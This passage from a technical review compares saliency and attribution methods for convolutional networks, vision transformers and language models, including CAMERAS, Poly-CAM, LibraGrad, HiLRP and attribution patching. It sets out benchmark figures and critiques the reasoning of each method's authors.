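The flat scores are not very surprising, because the z-plus rule preserves the total that each deep cell passes down. An area that gets a lot of credit in the 7 × 7 grid therefore keeps it in the 56 × 56 grid. The same mechanism gave relevance propagation its flat localisation scores on grids of four photographs, but it is little guide to the detail within each area. When the map went from 14 × 14 to 56 × 56 cells, FG-CAM's insertion score fell from 0.602 to 0.586 and its deletion score improved from 0.096 to 0.093. Both metrics usually move in these directions for finer maps, so neither change shows whether the detail is right.

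At the pixel level, FG-CAM scored higher on insertion minus deletion (0.521) than relevance propagation that used the same rules from the output onwards (0.454). The difference lies at the top of the network, where FG-CAM starts from Grad-CAM and so avoids using positive-only rules in the fully connected layers. Those rules lose class information fastest there. FG-CAM still uses them in the convolutional layers, so the fine structure within each area probably still depends little on the class.

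Qiu and colleagues also tried to remove noise from the deep map by keeping only its strongest components before passing it down. At 56 × 56 cells, this raised the share of the map inside the object's box from 51% to 65% but slightly lowered insertion minus deletion, from 0.494 to 0.486. The map looked more convincing and matched the annotation better, but it did not rank the network's evidence any better.

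### Enlarging the photograph

*CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, gets a finer grid without using shallow layers. It feeds the network progressively larger copies of the same photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels a side. For each copy that still gets the same prediction, it records the activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer and resizes them to match the original image. It averages the activations and the gradients separately over these copies, multiplies the two averages cell by cell, adds up the channels and discards negative scores. On a ResNet, the largest copy has a final grid of 32 × 32 cells, each about 7 pixels wide in the original image instead of 32.

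This makes the grid much finer, but the map still accounts only for the last step of the network. The table shows pointing-game accuracy on two collections of everyday photographs.

| Photographs | Network | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007, all | ResNet50 | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, harder | ResNet50 | 82.3% | 88.8% |
| COCO 2014, all | ResNet50 | 57.3% | 69.9% |
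| PASCAL VOC 2007, all | VGG16 | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, harder | VGG16 | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| COCO 2014, all | VGG16 | 54.2% | 55.4% |

On ResNet50, the gains from CAMERAS are larger than those Rebuffi and colleagues got by combining layers. Jalwana and colleagues attribute them partly to the spatial detail in the gradients, which Grad-CAM averages away. That explanation fits poorly, because at the last layer of a standard ResNet the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel. The gain there probably comes from the activations on the larger grids. On VGG16, where the gradients do vary between cells, CAMERAS improved little.

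The theoretical argument for CAMERAS also assumes that the activations of an enlarged photograph are a finer sampling of the original activations. This is wrong because a network's filters have a fixed size in pixels. In a copy four times as large, they cover much smaller parts of the object and may respond to different things. A CAMERAS map therefore explains how the network classifies a set of enlarged photographs. If the network recognised a dog by its outline at the original size and by its fur in the larger copies, the map would emphasise fur too much. Keeping only copies with the same prediction does not prevent this.

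Jalwana and colleagues also used the maps to guide adversarial attacks, penalising changes to pixels that the map did not mark. With this penalty, the changes needed to fool ResNet50 were 56.5% smaller on average. The test is interesting because it acts on the original network at the level of pixels. But the penalty itself encourages smaller changes, so the result would be stronger evidence if a coarse map that marked the same area had helped less.

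### Telling evidence from edges

Most of these tests cannot show where the fine detail comes from. The pointing game uses only one point from each map. A deep map filled in with edges from the photograph could score well on a removal test, because hiding a dog's edges makes the dog harder to recognize.

In the fused brain-scan maps of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, the finer layer supplied half the total. Randomising the classifier head reduced the fused map's correlation with the original to 0.280, slightly lower than the 0.307 for the deepest layer alone. If the finer layer's half had reflected only image structure, it would have stayed the same and kept the correlation higher. The finer layer's scores therefore seem to depend on how the classifier uses the features. This rules out a pure edge drawing, but it does not prove the detail correct, because noise in the gradients would also change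 with the head.

The evidence for Poly-CAM suggests the opposite. Englebert and colleagues randomised VGG16 from the top down and showed the resulting maps as pictures. The maps stopped distinguishing classes soon after the first step, but other features faded only gradually as the randomisation approached the input. This would be expected if the deep layers determine where the map highlights and the shallow layers provide the detail. It fits the method's design, which gives each shallow channel one weight for the whole image.

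*Relevance-CAM* reports that even shallow layers can extract class-specific information in some networks. If so, fine detail in a shallow layer's map is more likely to be evidence for the class. But the map combines that layer's activations with a signal from all later layers. Differences in how the later layers treat the classes can therefore change the map, even if the shallow features are the same for every class.

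A better test would put two small shapes inside one cell of the deepest grid and let only one determine the label. A deep map cannot separate them, so any difference in their scores would come from the finer layers. A method that only adds edges to a deep map would mark both shapes. Removing each shape in turn would confirm which one the network used.

For ordinary photographs, one could replace the shallow map with the output of an edge filter, changing nothing else in the method. If Poly-CAM or RefineCAM scored no better with its real shallow maps than with the edge filter, the fine detail would only improve the map's appearance. If it scored better, the difference would measure how much the shallow layers contribute.

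## Transformers, in which depth and grid size can vary separately

In a convolutional network, the grid shrinks with depth. When a 7 × 7 map from the end of ResNet-18 beats a 56 × 56 map from near the start, the reason could be better-developed features, a shorter part of the network to explain, or the averaging that comes with large cells. Comparing only maps of the same grid size covers just a short stretch of the network.

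A plain vision transformer keeps the same grid throughout. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through 12 blocks. Because the grid stays the same, a difference between maps from the third and eleventh blocks cannot come from resolution. Swin, a transformer built in stages, starts with 56 × 56 tokens and merges neighbouring groups of 2 × 2 three times, ending at 7 × 7 like ResNet. A pattern that appears in ResNet and Swin but not in ViT-B/16 is probably related to the shrinking grid.

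Comparing Swin with ViT-B/16 does not isolate the effect of grid size, because Swin also restricts which tokens can exchange information. ViT-B/16 shrinks the image only once, by a factor of 16 in its first step, but comparing a pixel map with a token map still changes both depth and resolution.

### Tokens that no longer stand for their own patch

A convolution combines neighbouring cells. Attention, the operation that mixes tokens in a transformer, can combine any two positions. Leaving out normalisation and some other details, it updates token $z_i$ to

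$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_j a_{ij} V z_j,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 over $j$. The weights depend on how well the two tokens match, so a single block can carry information from one corner of the photograph to the other. The bell curve that keeps a convolutional cell tied to the area beneath it has no equivalent here.

Attention rollout, a method that traces this mixing back to the input, assumes that half of each token stays in place at every block and half comes from other positions according to the weights. If the weights were uniform over 196 patches, the share of a token that came from its own patch after $L$ blocks would be

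$$\frac{1}{2^L} + \frac{1}{196}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^L}\right).$$

The share from a token's own patch is about 50% after one block, 6.7% after four and 0.5% after twelve, when it is hardly more than the share from any other patch. This is an extreme case, because real attention weights are not uniform, but the architecture does not rule it out.

Suppose a network copies evidence for "dog" from the dog's head into a token over the sky, and the class score depends on that token. A correct map of that layer marks the sky, even though hiding the sky in the photograph might not change the score. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) observed in *LeGrad* that maps of raw attention weights often mark a few isolated positions very strongly, frequently in the background. This is consistent with tokens holding information from outside their own patches, but attention weights alone don't show what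 the network used.

Rollout traces the mixing back but does not solve the problem, because it ignores the class. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable method under small image changes, but the highest point of its map fell inside the object's box only 64% of the time, against about 61% for a random point. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared rollout with three other methods by removing the 196 patches from most to least important and in reverse. Rollout scored 0.27 on ImageNet, against 0.34 for relevance propagation and 0.38 for the paper's own method. Every method ranked the same patches, so differences in the shape of the removed areas cannot explain the gap.

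ViT-B/16 also has an extra class token, and its classifier uses only that token. After the last block, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map there is blank. Researchers therefore have to take the map before the last block's attention. This means HiResCAM's guarantee at the last layer of a ResNet, where only a linear step remains, does not apply to ViT-B/16. It does apply to Swin, which averages its final tokens as ResNet does, if researchers take the map after the final normalisation.

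### One grid size, different results

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues includes several networks that have the same final grid but mix information across positions in different ways. The table shows the Grad-CAM results for these networks. A random map would put 18% of its total attribution on the object.

| Network | Grid | Mixing | Pointing game | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
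| ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 7 × 7 | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S | 7 × 7 | Attention within windows and across the image | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | Attention across the image | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 7 × 7 | Linear attention across the image | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention to reduce computation, but works on Swin, which has the same grid size, so the coarse grid can't be the cause. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention giving every cell information from the whole image. That doesn't fully explain it, since ViT-B/16 and MaxViT also mix information across the image. Even in ResNet, the last cells have receptive fields wider than the image.

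They also found that, over 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final activations varied only about half as much across the grid as Swin's. A weighted sum of nearly flat feature maps varies little from one location to another. Running HiResCAM at the same layer would help show whether averaging the gradients also contributes to the failure.

Plain pixel gradients perform poorly in transformers, whether or not the grid shrinks in stages. In the pointing game, they scored 0.65 on ViT-B/16 and 0.62 on Swin-B, both close to chance, compared with 0.82 on ResNet-50. Averaging gradients with SmoothGrad raised these scores to 0.85, 0.79 and 0.97, respectively.

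The stability results also depend on the layer from which the map is taken. Small image changes altered Grad-CAM++ maps far more on ViT-B/16 (average sensitivity 17.2) than on Swin-B (0.2). Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to global attention, which they argue can push a denominator in the Grad-CAM++ formula towards zero. But the Swin map comes from just before the final averaging, where all cells of a channel share one gradient, while the ViT map comes from before an attention step. The two models therefore differ in where the map is taken as well as in the type of attention. Even plain Grad-CAM's sensitivity on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when they reran it with different software, and they name the choice of layer as another possible reason for the drop.

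### Gradients that count twice or cancel out

Filtering helps transformers less than convolutional networks, as expected from the account of pooling and strides. Averaged over the seven gradient-based methods that Muzellec and colleagues tested, filtering raised the insertion-minus-deletion score by 0.054 on ResNet50, 0.046 on ConvNeXt and 0.019 on a vision transformer. The transformer does use a stride, since cutting an image into patches is a convolution with a stride of 16, but the windows don't overlap, so it avoids the checkerboard pattern.

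Even after filtering, the plain gradient on the transformer scored only 0.10, against 0.18 for RISE on the same network, so it evidently has problems besides fine noise. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) identified one that comes from multiplication and division.

FullGrad relies on the output being exactly the sum of the inputs and constants, each multiplied by its gradient. This does not hold in transformers, because they multiply and divide activations by one another. Attention multiplies tokens by weights computed from tokens, and layer normalisation divides each token by its own standard deviation. For a product $ab$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the output is 6, but each factor times its gradient is 6, for a total of 12. For a quotient $a/b$ with $a = 6$ and $b = 2$, the output is 3, but the scores are 3 and −3, for a total of 0. These errors are systematic,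 so smoothing cannot remove them.

LibraGrad treats the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass. In the quotient, $a$ then gets 3 and $b$ gets 0, which add up to the output. The map therefore shows the information that attention passed along, but not what determined the attention weights. A patch that matters only because it directs attention to another patch gets no credit for that, even if hiding it would change the answer.

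The next table shows a deletion test on ViT-B with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Higher scores mean that removing the highest-ranked parts did more damage, and a random order scored 26.5.

| Map | Ordinary gradient | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, at the input | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| FullGrad+, which adds up all layers | 44.2 | 63.1 |

The correction helped FullGrad+ most and the input map least. On a set of medical X-rays, it lowered the input map's score from 25.5 to 21.6. Unbalanced gradients are therefore not the main reason input maps do badly. The FullGrad+ maps from different blocks all have the same grid, so FullGrad+'s lead over HiResCAM does not come from combining coarse layers with fine ones. It may come partly from the constants that FullGrad+ also counts.

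Localisation scores can miss such errors. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP, a set of relevance rules for plain transformers, to transformers with stages, which need some rules it lacks. The total relevance at the input, which should equal the class score, was 3.08 times that score on Swin-B and zero on PVT-v2. The maps still hit the object 98% of the time on Swin-B and 80% on PVT-v2.

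*HiLRP* adds rules for merging tokens, which brought the totals to 0.77 and 0.38 of the class score. Nishankar and colleagues also compared maps with Shapley values, which measure how much each image segment changes the class score on average when added to random sets of other segments. On a small Swin, the rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for the plain gradient and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients.

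A map traced back to the pixels can thus rank regions about as well as a last-layer map, as filtered and smoothed gradients did in convolutional networks. The test covers only regions, and HiLRP's rules favour positive contributions, so the warning that fine detail can depend little on the class may apply here too. The study shares its lead author and most of its baseline scores with the benchmark of 13 methods, so neither independently confirms the other.

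### Which blocks to read

Bousselham and colleagues found that Grad-CAM worked best at layer 8 of 12 in ViT-B/16, whereas in ResNet50 and VGG16 the last convolutional stage gave the best Grad-CAM maps. ViT-B/16 has the same grid size at every layer, so resolution cannot explain why layer 8 did better than later layers. Token mixing and the class token are both plausible causes.

LeGrad makes one attribution map per block. It averages the tokens after a block, applies the final classifier to that average as if the network ended there, and computes the gradient of the resulting score with respect to the block's attention weights. It then discards negative gradients and averages the maps from all blocks. Each map covers only one block and an intermediate score that the network never outputs, so averaging the maps does not explain the whole network the way a gradient carried back to the input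 does.

The best number of blocks depended on the model and the test. When Bousselham and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked regions first, ViT-B/16 did best with few blocks, while two larger models improved with more. When they used text prompts to locate objects, all three models improved with more blocks until they reached a plateau. Extra resolution cannot explain these gains. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that larger models gather information about the class over more layers, and averaging may also remove noise.

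Swin's earlier layers have finer grids, but combining layers often made maps worse. Domeniconi and colleagues applied RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several depths, to Swin-Tiny. The ARCC score fell from 0.15 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM++, from 0.28 to 0.09 for ShapleyCAM, from 0.28 to 0.19 for Guided Grad-CAM and from 0.30 to 0.27 for LayerCAM. Only Score-CAM improved, from 0.41 to 0.50. Scores varied between photographs, with standard deviations of up to 0.32, but averaging over 1,000 photographs leaves an uncertainty of about 0.01 in each mean.

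ConvNeXt-Tiny is a useful comparison because it borrows layer normalisation and smooth activations from transformers but has no attention. RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score on that network, which suggests that attention causes the problem in Swin. Score-CAM's improvement also suggests this, since it sets its weights by masking the image and needs no gradients. Alternatively, one misplaced map from a middle stage may spoil the product. Repeating the test with LibraGrad's corrected gradients would help distinguish these explanations.

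### Language models

Language models also keep the same number of tokens in every layer, one for each word or piece of a word, and attention mixes information between them. A high score for the word "bank" in a late layer may therefore reflect other words in the sentence.

Researchers often want to know the effect of a single component, such as one attention head. Activation patching measures it directly by replacing the component's output $A$ with the output $A'$ it has for another text, which takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from one backward pass:

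$$y(A') - y(A) \approx \sum_i (A'_i - A_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i}.$$

This is input times gradient with $A'$ as the baseline, so it fails where the response is flat. Suppose a token divides its attention between two others, and the first's matching score is 6 higher than the second's. The first gets 99.75% of the attention, and the slope of its share with respect to the score difference is 0.0025. Making the scores equal would cut its share to 50%, a fall of almost 50 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a fall of 1.5. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. If the propagation rules hold the attention weights constant, as LibraGrad does, the predicted fall is zero.

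Early components have more attention layers after them where this can happen, so the estimate should usually be more reliable for components near the output. But errors from different layers can cancel, so testing this prediction requires intervening directly at each depth.

Some methods avoid the linear estimate. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by optimising how well the highest-ranked parts preserve the model's answer. In a trial on ViT-B/16 with one photograph of a dog and a cat, it did best on the test that keeps only the highest-ranked patches and replaces the rest with patches from a neutral image. The method optimises this same measure, so the trial mainly confirms that it runs on a vision transformer.
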